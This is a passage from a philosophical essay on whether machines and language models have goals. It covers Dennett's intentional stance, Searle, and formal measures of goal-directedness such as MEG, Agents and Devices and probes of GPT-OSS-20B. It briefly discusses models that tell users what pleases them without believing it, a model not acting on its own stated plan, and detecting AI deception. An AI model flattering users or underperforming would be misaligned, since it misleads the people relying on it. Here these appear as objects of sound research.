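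The design stance relies on what each part is for, regardless of its materials. A player who knew the program could follow its instructions step by step to predict the machine's reply. The prediction holds only if the machine works as its designers intended, so a blown component would make it wrong.

The intentional stance also assumes that the design is good. The player ascribes goals to the computer, such as checkmate and winning pieces, along with information about the position, and then works out the most rational move. If the computer's queen is under attack and it can save her without losing anything else, it will probably do so. Such predictions are risky because they fail if the program has a weakness that makes it overlook the threat, and because they depend on how well the player understands chess. But Dennett said in 1971 that the best chess computers had already become too complex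 for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

The same person can change stances without contradiction, taking the intentional stance to play against the machine, the design stance to redesign it and the physical stance to repair it. McCarthy agrees with most of this but thinks Dennett credits chess programs with too much. The programs of the time had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general. No program could represent the thought that Black has a weak pawn that White might exploit by pressuring it.

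The design stance is enough to predict what a thermostat will do. A householder who knows what the dial is for can predict that the heating will come on when the room gets cold, without knowing about metal strips or mentioning wants. This weakens McCarthy's point about thermostats with different mechanisms, since the design stance ignores those differences too. McCarthy seems to accept this in *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), which says that if thermostats were the only machines around, "we wouldn't bother with the concept of belief at all". But he defends the manufacturer of an electric blanket whose instructions warned that a control left on a radiator would "think" the whole room was hot. Some customers would find that easier to follow than an explanation of the mechanism.

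Jonathan Bennett's *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* distinguishes animals from thermostats by what unifies their behaviour. A single mechanism covers all the occasions on which a thermostat "wants" the room to be warmer. An animal looks for food in many ways, in response to different sights and smells, and no single chemical explanation covers just those occasions. In each case, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will get it. If we described only the physiology, we would lose that generalisation.

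McCarthy's imaginary climate controller is more like the animal. It stores the temperature each member of a family prefers, detects who is in the room, and works out a compromise. Someone who is too hot might guess that it has forgotten what she likes, that it has mistaken her for Grandpa, or that it is trying to cool the room but a valve has stuck. Each guess suggests a different remedy, and even a child who could not read the manual could say, "Tell it Grandpa's not here now." McCarthy concludes that describing a machine this way is useful when nobody, or only an expert, understands it physically.

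Even complete knowledge of the physics might not remove the need for such descriptions. McCarthy imagines robots that live inside the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. The robots know this rule, which is all the physics in their world, and how every cell started. But a robot can only simulate its world more slowly than the world runs, so the simulation never catches up with the present. McCarthy claims, without proof, that a robot competing with others would have to ascribe purposes and beliefs to them.

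### Whether the patterns are real

In 1971 Dennett declined to say whether the chess computer really has beliefs and desires. His definition requires only that we can predict its behaviour by ascribing them to it, and a player who prefers the terms "information" and "goal-specifications" will predict the same moves. He wrote that the choice of stance is "pragmatic, and is not intrinsically right or wrong". He also wrote that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of whoever is trying to predict it, which sounds much like the observer version of the projection view.

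Dennett's later work moves away from that. *True Believers* contrasts two views of what it is to have a belief. On one, it is like having a virus, an objective internal fact that outsiders can make educated guesses about. On the other, it is more like having style or talent, which depends on how other people interpret the person. Dennett wanted something in between. He imagines a Martian who predicts human affairs by charting physical paths, and an Earthling who predicts them by considering what the people involved believe and want. The Earthling's success would look like a miracle to anyone without that method. In a passage from the essay quoted on *The intentional stance*, a Lancaster University page, Dennett writes that the patterns the Earthling uses "impose themselves, not quite inexorably but with great vigor", despite all sorts of physical disturbance.

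Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, connects the reality of a pattern with how far it lets us compress a description. Suppose a picture has ten rows of 90 dots, and each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, except that the printer got nine of the 900 dots wrong. Listing every dot takes 900 bits, at one bit each. We could also state the rule and list the nine mistakes. Ten bits are enough to identify any one dot, so the mistakes take 90 bits, and the rule is short. The pattern exists despite the mistakes, and would exist even if nobody noticed it. If the printer had coloured every dot at random, there would almost certainly be no description shorter than the full list.

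"It is trying to save its queen" describes a great many of a chess program's moves in a few words, though it leaves out nearly everything about the circuits and is sometimes wrong. How well it predicts those moves doesn't depend on whether an observer chooses to use it. Philosophers still argue about how much this establishes. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how far Dennett's account is committed to realism, and proposes a stricter test: a physical system clearly contains a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's states into the pattern. This would rule out interpretations that come mostly from the interpreter rather than the system.

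### Searle's objection

John Searle accepts that people talk about machines in this way, but denies that they are describing the machines literally. According to Allen (2001), in *Intentionality*, Searle holds that human mental states always involve understanding and are therefore about things in their own right. A computer can run a program without understanding anything, so for Searle, ascribing beliefs or goals to it is at best a metaphor that depends on the minds of its users. He also rejects the comparison between a thermostat's "beliefs" and a person's.

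On this view a machine's goals are observer-relative, meaning they exist only because of how people treat or interpret the machine. A stone has mass whether or not anyone knows it, but it is a paperweight only because someone uses it as one. Minsky thought all wanting depends on an observer. Searle thinks people really do want things and computers do not, so his objection, unlike Minsky's view, treats machines differently from people.

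One reply is that the paperweight is a poor comparison. If we already know a stone's weight and shape, calling it a paperweight doesn't help us predict how it will move. But assuming that a chess program is trying to win helps us predict its moves, even in positions that have never arisen before. An opponent who wants the program to lose can use the same assumption, and opponents who ignore it get checkmated. That would be odd if the goal existed only in the opponent's mind.

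Christian List develops this reply in *Can AI systems have free will?* He thinks Dennett is wrong to define agency in terms of successful prediction, because this seems to make agency depend on the observer. List instead treats successful prediction as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive but isn't what makes them able to. Physicists explain a great deal by assuming that gravity exists, which is a reason to believe that it does. Similarly, if we can explain a system well by treating it as an agent, and especially if we can't explain it well otherwise, we have a reason to believe that it is one.

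Searle could give a simpler explanation, that treating the chess computer as if it wanted to win works because programmers built it to behave that way. Dennett similarly expects the intentional stance to work where deliberate design or natural selection has fitted behaviour to a purpose, which is why we can predict that a mouse will choose the hole with the cheese and not the one with the cat. Design explains how the machine came to be predictable, but the programmers are not choosing its moves during the game, so something in the machine must be choosing them in a way that favours winning. The remaining disagreement is about whether to call that "wanting". Prediction alone cannot settle it, since ancient astronomers predicted the positions of planets fairly well using circles that did not exist.

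Allen complains that nothing an AI system could do would convince Searle that its states were really about anything, so evidence can no longer answer the question. McCarthy objects to the Chinese Room itself, arguing that the set of rules understands Chinese even if the man following it does not, just as a program may understand something that the computer running it does not.

The argument from success requires real predictions, because explanations after the event are too easy to construct. Allen quotes an example from the philosopher Alexander Rosenberg, in which a man lights a cigarette because he believes that the theory of relativity is false. This makes sense if he also believes that someone has just asked him about relativity and that people there signal disagreement by lighting up. With enough extra beliefs, we could explain anything. Allen replies that we normally have independent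 evidence of what someone believes. Explaining Joe's umbrella by his belief that it will rain is circular if the umbrella is our only evidence of that belief, but not if he has also warned his friends and put his houseplants outside.

List would credit a system with making choices only if that description is "explanatorily clearly superior" to the alternatives. He thinks that thermostats fail this test, and that a chess computer does too because we can describe it as a device with a fixed rule that assigns one move to each position. He seems right about thermostats, but his verdict on chess is less convincing. Nobody could write out the rule position by position, and the obvious way to state it briefly is that the computer picks the move that scores best on its measure of success. List acknowledges in a note that a rule stated this way may still involve the idea of choice.

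### Seeing goals in moving shapes

People are quick to see goals, which is a reason to distrust our impressions of machines. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel published an experiment in which people watched a short animated film of moving geometric figures, including triangles and a circle. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants saw a social scene, with pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Later experiments found that even simple patterns of motion can give an impression of life and purpose.

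Freire and colleagues review several explanations. One, from the psychologist Justin Barrett, is that evolution has made us oversensitive to agents because mistaking a predator for a bush may be fatal, while mistaking a bush moving in the wind for a predator wastes only a little effort. Language may add to the tendency. A sentence such as "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" has the same grammar as a sentence about a person, and may suggest that ChatGPT means something by what it says.

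People tend to see goals in things that have none, so an impression of purpose is weak evidence, but it can still be correct. Suppose that people look at 200 things, half of which have goals. They see a goal in 95 of the 100 things that have one and in 60 of the 100 that do not. They over-ascribe badly, yet 95 of their 155 ascriptions, or about 61%, are correct. We rely on the same habit when we judge that a friend wants to leave a party, and we are often right. To show that a particular ascription is wrong, we have to examine the thing itself.

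The triangles fail this test. The film fixes their movements in advance, so a triangle would not go around an obstacle put in its way. As the projection view says, the pursuit that viewers see comes from the film-makers and the viewers' own interpretation. ELIZA fails too, because its rules for turning statements into questions predict its replies better than the assumption that it cares about the user. A chess program, by contrast, looks for another line of attack if its opponent blocks one.

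### Language models

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever claim that the impression of agency soon fades in a conversation with ELIZA but lasts in one with a large language model. Freire and colleagues reply that a model's accuracy can decline over a long conversation, and that better performance might only strengthen the illusion. More conversation will not settle whether the models have agency, so it helps to look both inside them and at what they do over many steps.

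In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that beliefs and desires require both internal states that represent the world and stable dispositions to act. They find much better evidence for the internal states than for the dispositions.

One of Goldstein and Levinstein's main examples is a network called Othello-GPT. Its makers trained it to continue lists of moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. They then trained a separate program, called a probe, to work out the state of each square from the network's internal activity, and the probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. This didn't show that the network used the information, so the researchers altered the internal activity to correspond to a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to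 suit the new board. Goldstein and Levinstein note some evidence that the network also relies on a patchwork of rules of thumb.

When Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models, writes rhyming verse, features that stand for a possible rhyming word become active before it writes the line that will end with that word. This finding bears more directly on goals because it resembles Minsky's requirement of a description of the wanted state. The model represents a word it has not yet written and builds a line that leads to it.

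The evidence about action is more mixed. Goldstein and Levinstein cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. An earlier version of ChatGPT made higher offers if it had previously played the responder, while GPT-4 did not change its offers. Coding agents provide stronger evidence, because they divide a long task into parts and often write out a plan before following it. We can naturally describe such an agent as wanting to meet the user's specification and having beliefs about the current state of the code.

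Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution. The user's prompt sets the agent's goal, training may have produced a patchwork of tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires, and agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, although this objection is weaker now that developers give many of them lasting memory. It makes no difference to prediction that the user sets the goal, since Dennett's chess player doesn't need to know where the computer's goals came from. A patchwork of tendencies would matter much more, because predictions based on goals would fail.

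They regard instability as potentially the most serious problem. A small change in the wording of a question can produce very different behaviour, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by various means. They consider two replies. Each conversation may create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a good poem. Or a single goal, such as pleasing the user, may explain all the variation, and the model may not always believe what it writes.

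Either reply could become as unfalsifiable as the story about the cigarette. If we may posit a new agent whenever the behaviour changes, no behaviour could count against the hypothesis of separate agents. That hypothesis has content only if a goal we ascribe early in a conversation predicts what the model does later, after obstacles and distractions. The hypothesis about pleasing the user should let us predict when a model will agree with a user who is wrong. Goldstein and Levinstein call for more research on how far a model's strategies survive changes of prompt, and leave open whether language models have beliefs and desires. Other researchers have tried to measure goal-directedness numerically.

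List disagrees with Freire and colleagues about what a successful prediction would establish. Freire and colleagues treat the intentional stance as a practical strategy "without any metaphysical implication". They think the claim that a model really has intentions needs separate evidence, and they find no strong evidence of that kind. List thinks that a good enough explanation in terms of goals is itself evidence of real agency, and that we already have good reasons to view many AI systems as agents.

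The two positions are closer than they look. Freire and colleagues are right that adopting the stance shows nothing, since anyone can adopt it toward a triangle. List's claim is about cases where the stance succeeds and other explanations do not, and that success does need explaining. For language models, though, there is an unusual rival explanation. They learned from text written by people with goals, so a model could produce the words of someone who wants something simply by continuing the text plausibly. Freire and colleagues favour a similar suggestion from Murray Shanahan and colleagues, that we should understand a model's conversation as role-play.

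Role-play is a good explanation when a chatbot types "I want to help you," but it explains less when a coding agent spends hours changing a program until its tests pass. We could ascribe the goal of passing the tests to a programmer the model is playing, rather than to the model itself, but we would still need that goal to predict what the model will do when the next test fails.

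## Attempts to measure whether a system pursues a goal

If we ascribe a goal to a coding agent because the goal predicts what the agent will do after the next failed test, we should be able to ask how accurate those predictions are. Since 2018, several groups of computer scientists have tried to measure this. Their measures differ mainly in whether they compare the goal with random behaviour, a mechanical description of the system, or the best performance the system is capable of.

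### Predicting better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). Under MEG, a system's behaviour is directed at an outcome to the extent that we can predict the behaviour better than chance by assuming the system optimises for that outcome. Their running example is a mouse that starts in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese at the left or right end equally often. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves left or right.

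We first need to know what behaviour to expect from a mouse that is after the cheese. Expecting it never to make a mistake would be too strict, since a clumsy mouse can want cheese too. So MacDermott and colleagues consider every rate of success the mouse could have, and for each rate they take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse beyond its rate of success. They then choose whichever of these predictions fits the real mouse best, and compare it with a blind guess:

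MEG(π) = max over π′ of E<sub>π</sub> [ Σ ( log π′(*D* | *S*) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

Here π is the mouse's actual policy and π′ is one of the predicted policies. *D* is a decision, *S* is what the mouse observes when it makes that decision, and *n* is the number of options. The sum runs over all decisions, and E<sub>π</sub> is the average over what the mouse actually does.

The example has one decision and two options. If the mouse goes to the cheese with probability *p*, the best prediction is that it will do so with probability *p*, and the formula reduces to:

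MEG = *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*) + ln 2

A mouse that chooses the cheese half the time scores 0. One that chooses it 90% of the time scores 0.9 × (−0.105) + 0.1 × (−2.303) + 0.693, or about 0.37. One that always chooses it scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a single decision. MEG measures how much evidence the behaviour provides for a goal, so a longer series of decisions can score higher.

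The measure also distinguishes between the two heaters. Suppose a room is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. A thermostat turns the heater on whenever the room is cold and off whenever it is warm, so it scores 0.69 for keeping the room comfortable. A timer that runs the heater for a third of every hour sets the heater correctly only half the time, so it scores 0.

A thermostat wired backwards, so that it heats a warm room, also scores 0.69, as does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese. They get the same score because behaviour that reliably prevents an outcome is as predictable as behaviour that reliably produces it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that anyone who dislikes this result can make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

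The marble in a bowl is a harder case, because it gets the maximum score if we call the direction in which it rolls a "decision" and the bottom of the bowl its target. This happens because the formula compares the hypothesis of a goal only with chance, and not with gravity, which is the serious alternative explanation for the marble's motion.

### Predicting better than a mechanism

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, had already compared goals with that kind of rival. Their "device" hypotheses describe a system by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. Their "agent" hypotheses name something the system is trying to achieve, and derive its actions from that. If an observer starts by thinking the two kinds of description equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

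P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>g</sub> / (*M*<sub>d</sub> + *M*<sub>g</sub>)

*M*<sub>g</sub> is the average probability that the agent hypotheses assigned to the behaviour before it happened, and *M*<sub>d</sub> is the same average for the device hypotheses. If *M*<sub>g</sub> were 0.004 and *M*<sub>d</sub> were 0.001, the probability that the system is an agent would be 80%.

A falling stone is better described as a device. Saying that it wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly. The same would apply to the marble. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. For the network that chose moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a mechanical description would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary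 weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Under each device hypothesis, the triangle's next move depended on its last move and the kind of square in front of it. Under each agent hypothesis, the triangle headed for one of the balloons, with some rate of error. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each kind of hypothesis assigned to the triangle's path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

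| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moving at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

A system that takes the direct path to the magenta balloon is about 940 times as likely to be an agent as a device. A rule for turning predicts the wall-following triangle's path much better than a desire to avoid walls does. The formula gives the random path a 92% probability of being a device's, although neither kind of hypothesis predicts it well. The formula compares only these two descriptions, so a high probability for one may only mean that the other is worse.

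One could test the idea that a language model is a different agent in each conversation in the way Orseau and colleagues tested the path that switches balloons. They allow the goal to change but treat a change as improbable, with a chance of 1 in *t* + 1 at step *t*, so every change counts against the hypothesis that the path is an agent's. The path that switches balloons is still clearly an agent's. Allowing changes made little difference for the other paths, including the random one.

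If Orseau and colleagues had not allowed changes of goal, the agent figure for the switching path would have been 92.1, and the test would have favored the device description. So the result depends on which hypotheses the observer considers, and the experimenters chose the four possible goals themselves. They accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

### Separating effort from ability

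A system may also do badly because it lacks the ability to do better. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how far a model uses the abilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

In one task, a language model has to choose two blocks that make the tallest possible tower. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but every measurement is slightly wrong. A separate test shows how accurately the model can measure a single block when that is its only job. Suppose towers built from random pairs average 15 cm, the model's measuring skill would allow an average of 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. The model has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choice, so its score is 0.75.

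The researchers tested the models in March and April 2025 and found that most did not fully use their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the model and not just the task.

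Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the score covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may also have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early could be putting less than full effort into building the tower, or it could be trying as well as it can to both build the tower and finish promptly.

*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) proposes a measure intended to avoid naming a goal. A policy could be generated by picking a reward at random and working out a nearly optimal way to earn it, or by picking the actions themselves at random. The policy is goal-directed to the extent that the first method is more likely to produce it. Xu and Rivera trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart in small artificial problems with ten states and four actions. The most useful clue was whether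 a policy stayed in the same state, which random policies did more often.

To apply this idea to a language model, Xu and Rivera had to use a sparse training signal as a substitute for goal pursuit. They compared versions of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B trained on a signal from one token in each text with versions trained on a signal from every token. A classifier could tell the two kinds apart by their internal activity, even on a second set of problems. But a model trained on a sparse signal need not be pursuing a goal, so this result is not direct evidence that the classifier can detect goal pursuit.

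### What behaviour cannot settle

All these measures involve assumptions about how a system with a goal would behave. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that some such assumption is unavoidable. They imagine an observer who knows a person's policy, π, which is what the person would do in every situation. The observer tries to split π into a reward function *R*, which represents what the person wants, and a planner *p*, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. A pair fits the evidence if *p*(*R*) = π.

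Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is. So a mouse that always goes to the cheese might want cheese, want to starve or want nothing. More observation would not settle which, because the observer already knows everything the mouse would do.

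The natural reply is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann define the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. They then prove two further results, assuming a programming language in which a few basic operations, such as negating a reward, take little code.

- Some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits. One combines the planner that always produces π with a reward of zero for everything. Another combines a planner that takes the largest immediate reward with a reward for doing exactly what π does.
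- Any pair has an opposite of about the same simplicity, with the reward reversed and a planner that reverses it back. The opposite of a mouse that loves cheese and acts sensibly is one that hates cheese and reliably chooses what it hates.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible account of someone's wants is more complicated than the absurd ones, partly because human biases are so numerous and detailed, but they do not prove it. They also do not prove that people have no preferences, or that nobody can infer them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, describes how an observer who can watch a system in any environment can work out its reward to within a small error. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, this method requires the assumption that the system acts optimally, which its behaviour cannot establish.

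Suppose a woman keeps losing at chess. She may want to win but play badly, or she may want to lose. We could test this by giving her lessons and seeing whether she starts winning, but only if we assume that lessons make people better at getting what they want. We cannot establish that from her games. We constantly make such assumptions about each other, and usually agree on them.

The theorem applies to people and machines alike, so it doesn't support the view that people have goals while machines only seem to. We can ignore the ambiguity when predicting where the mouse will go, because the opposite pair predicts the same moves in every situation, but we have to resolve it if we want to give the mouse what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann were concerned with this second problem because they were writing about AI systems that try to learn human preferences in order to serve them.

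### Whether the measurement can be objective

Rajcic and Søgaard base much of their case against objective measurement on variations of the mouse example.

In one variation, the maze contains no cheese. Every route is then equally good for obtaining cheese, so a mouse wandering at random is indistinguishable from one pursuing cheese. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores 0 for an outcome it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest score available in that maze, so all behaviour there is equally directed at the cheese. It seems better to conclude that this maze provides no evidence either way, and to test the mouse in one that contains cheese.

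That remedy is not always available. The computer that searches for positive whole numbers with *p*² = 2*q*² cannot affect whether it finds a pair, since no pair exists. It scores 0 for finding one in any environment, even though its goal is definite. The measure misses this goal, and we would have to read the program to discover it.

Rajcic and Søgaard also replace the mouse with a stone that cannot move. They accept that the theorem about outcomes beyond a system's control may deal with the stone, and they suggest that correcting for ability, as Everitt and colleagues do, could also help. But that correction gives the stone no score, because its actual result, the random result and the best result it is capable of are all the same, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0. The formula needs a rule for when it applies, but this is hardly a reason to give up measuring.

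Next they replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. They think the result will depend on how we set up the model. But if every move leads to equal utility, the only prediction MEG allows is a random guess, so the mouse scores 0. That score is right, because falling into a black hole it couldn't avoid is no evidence that the mouse wanted to fall in.

A more serious problem is how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that goes to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry. MacDermott and colleagues ran into this problem in experiments on a grid where the goal covered between one and four squares. The best policy for a wide goal went to the nearest goal squares. As they widened the goal, the policy's goal-directedness score for that goal fell, but its score stayed high when the method searched for the best-fitting goal.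 The policy looked strongly directed at only the nearest squares, a narrower goal than the one the experimenters had set.

Experiments can rule out some descriptions of the mouse's goal. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse would chase a replacement piece of cheese, or go for cheese that it could only eat later, and we could test both. If it ignores a yellow block of wax, it is not simply after yellow things. However many experiments we run, some finer descriptions will fit the results equally well, so we cannot infer one exact goal from behaviour. We can still establish that the mouse is after cheese and not wax.

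Rajcic and Søgaard's last variation has two mice that can respond to each other. If one moves away from the cheese, it may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Each mouse then has to reason about the other's reasoning, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This makes it hard to measure goals among many interacting AI agents. But a quantity can be hard to calculate and still be objective, and they say that failing to measure something is not evidence that it is absent. An experimenter could also simplify the problem by training one mouse to behave in a fixed way and treating it as part of the other's maze.

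In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, choosing a reference frame includes deciding where a thermostat's boundary lies, what principle determines which goals are meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. Without such a principle, a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20, and a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A working thermostat switches the heater on and off as the temperature changes, but it always follows the same rule, so we could call it adaptive or fixed.

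These choices are less arbitrary than the paper claims. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the track, and both are matters of fact. Similarly, once we have chosen the variables and the goals to compare, the mouse's score depends on what the mouse does. Some choices are also better than others, since a frame that treats the broken thermostat like a working one will mislead us when someone opens a window. The comparison with speed is limited, because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, while the paper does not yet have a mathematical definition of a frame for agency. It suggests that we might choose between frames by how well they predict.

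### Looking inside a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines tests of behaviour with evidence from inside the system. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square, one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open spaces to mazes. The model chose worse moves in larger grids and in those with more walls. Its performance did not change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal.

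The researchers also added objects to the grids. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. They suspect that it had learned from its training text that keys in games are worth having. "It wants to reach the goal square" is therefore a good but incomplete description of the model.

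Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's internal activations, as researchers had done with Othello-GPT. Their better probe was right about 70% of the time overall and 75.7% of the time on 11 × 11 grids, where a simpler, linear probe was right 39.1% of the time. The resulting maps were blurred, but on average they placed the model and the goal less than two steps from their true positions. After the model had written out its reasoning, the accuracy of the maps fell from 75% to 60%, while a separate probe's accuracy in predicting the model's next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

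They then compared the model's moves with the decoded maps. On average, 82.5% of the moves were the best available according to the map. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, 57.9% were right according to the map. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from a false picture of the grid and not from indifference to the goal. The 57.9% probably overstates the effect, because some wrong moves will match an inaccurate map by chance. Slightly more of the moves, about 87%, were the best available in the real grid.

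*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess an animal's motives, because most animals spend their time feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, and behaviour alone leaves the question open. A probe helps by providing evidence about the model's beliefs that is separate from the behaviour we are trying to explain, much as Joe's houseplants provided evidence about his beliefs that was separate from his umbrella.

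The probes do not show what goal the model has, however, because a model told to avoid the goal square would also need to represent its location. The map and the moves together support ascribing a goal to the model. Even then, Armstrong and Mindermann's opposite pair remains possible in principle, though it does not change what we should expect the model to do.

Rajcic and Søgaard have two objections to looking for goals inside a system. Different systems may pursue the same goal by different internal means, and a goal may depend partly on the outside world, as when a mouse finds cheese by looking for something yellow. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and found that a probe could not identify the task from a network's weights. These are good reasons to doubt that one detector will find goals in every system, but weaker reasons against studying a particular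 system closely. Arghal and colleagues recovered useful information by probing a model's activity instead of its weights.

A more pressing doubt is whether the model uses the maps that the probes find. In Othello-GPT, changing the internal board changed the moves. Arghal and colleagues similarly replaced parts of their model's internal activity with activity from a grid in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. Changing a single layer at the points where they had read the maps had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, and only at the part of the text describing the grid or just before the model gave its move. They also knew the intended goal because they had put it in the prompt, which researchers can't rely on when they dispute what goal a misbehaving model was pursuing.

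## Whether a goal given by a designer belongs to the machine

In the grid experiments, researchers chose the goal square and put it in the prompt, and the model headed for it. The measures of goal-directedness would give the same score whoever had chosen the square. But under step 2 of the projection view, whose goal it is depends on who chose it, because a purpose that comes from a designer belongs to the designer. If that is right, a machine could pass every behavioural test and still only be carrying out someone else's purpose.

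### Borrowed meaning

The idea behind step 2 comes from the study of intentionality, or aboutness. In *Intentionality*, Dennett and Haugeland (1987) point out that a belief can be about icebergs, though an iceberg is not about anything. Sentences, maps and films are also about things, but apparently only because people with minds make and use them. The written sentence "Napoleon went into exile on Elba" is about Napoleon because it belongs to a language whose speakers have beliefs about him. Philosophers call this derived intentionality. The speakers' beliefs have original intentionality if they do not get their aboutness from anything else.

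Dennett and Haugeland illustrate the distinction with an encyclopedia, which contains information about thousands of things, but only because people designed it for readers. Suppose someone puts the text into a computer that answers typed questions. A naive user might think a person was replying, but the system is still a tool whose only goal is the "artificial and derived" one of answering correctly. A chess computer has the more ambitious goal of beating its opponent, and some of its internal states represent positions on the board. Many people feel that it is still just a more elaborate encyclopedia. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive but "not really an argument".

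A computer manipulates tokens according to rules, and the same rules can govern very different tokens. In peg solitaire, the player jumps one peg over another into an empty hole and removes the jumped peg, aiming to finish with a single peg in the centre. Haugeland (1981), in *Semantic engines*, describes another game, in which the player moves dominoes between two baskets three at a time, and shows that every position and move in it corresponds to one in peg solitaire. A computer playing one game would therefore also be playing the other, and nothing in its rules would make its symbols stand for pegs rather than dominoes. People have to make that connection, and Searle thinks that programmers and users do so for everything a computer appears to mean or want.

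### Popa's case for the designers

Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* probably defends the strongest form of step 2, because it concedes nearly everything that behavioural tests could establish. Popa accepts that an AI system can be a minimal agent, meaning that it is distinct from its surroundings and acts by itself according to a goal or norm. Such a system can cope with situations its designers did not foresee and set its own sub-goals. But Popa argues that its main goal belongs to the people who researched, designed and approved it.

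Popa's example is software that monitors a user's mental health. It learns to recognise warning signs that nobody listed in advance, and when the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm. It errs in that direction because its designers wanted people to seek help, and its workings alone do not explain the error. Popa would likewise say that if scientists made artificial organisms able to reproduce because breeding was cheaper than building each generation from scratch, the offspring would exist for the sake of the research.

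Much of the argument is about responsibility. Suppose the software prematurely classifies a user as recovered, and the user becomes ill again. Its calculations may be too obscure for anyone to say what went wrong, and some philosophers conclude that nobody is responsible. Popa replies that we can understand the designers' goals even when we can't understand the calculations. We can ask whether the design served those goals and hold the designers responsible, possibly along with the medical professionals who thought the software suitable for that patient.

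This is convincing about responsibility, but someone can be responsible for what a creature does without owning its goals. A man who trains his dog to attack strangers is to blame when it bites the postman, but the dog still wants to bite the postman. The comparison with living things also has a gap, because Popa attributes the goals of survival and reproduction to organisms, although organisms did not choose these goals and many cannot represent them. The remaining difference is that somebody designed the machine, and the dispute is over whether that matters.

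### The coin-checker in Panama

In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) attacks the distinction between derived and original intentionality, starting with the example of a soft-drink machine. The machine contains a device that accepts US quarters and rejects most other objects. When a quarter goes in, the device enters a state, Q, that we could loosely translate as "this is a quarter". Some worthless metal discs also put it into Q, and we call those cases mistakes, but nothing in the device itself makes them so. It is a detector of quarters, rather than of quarters and discs, only because its makers and owners want quarters.

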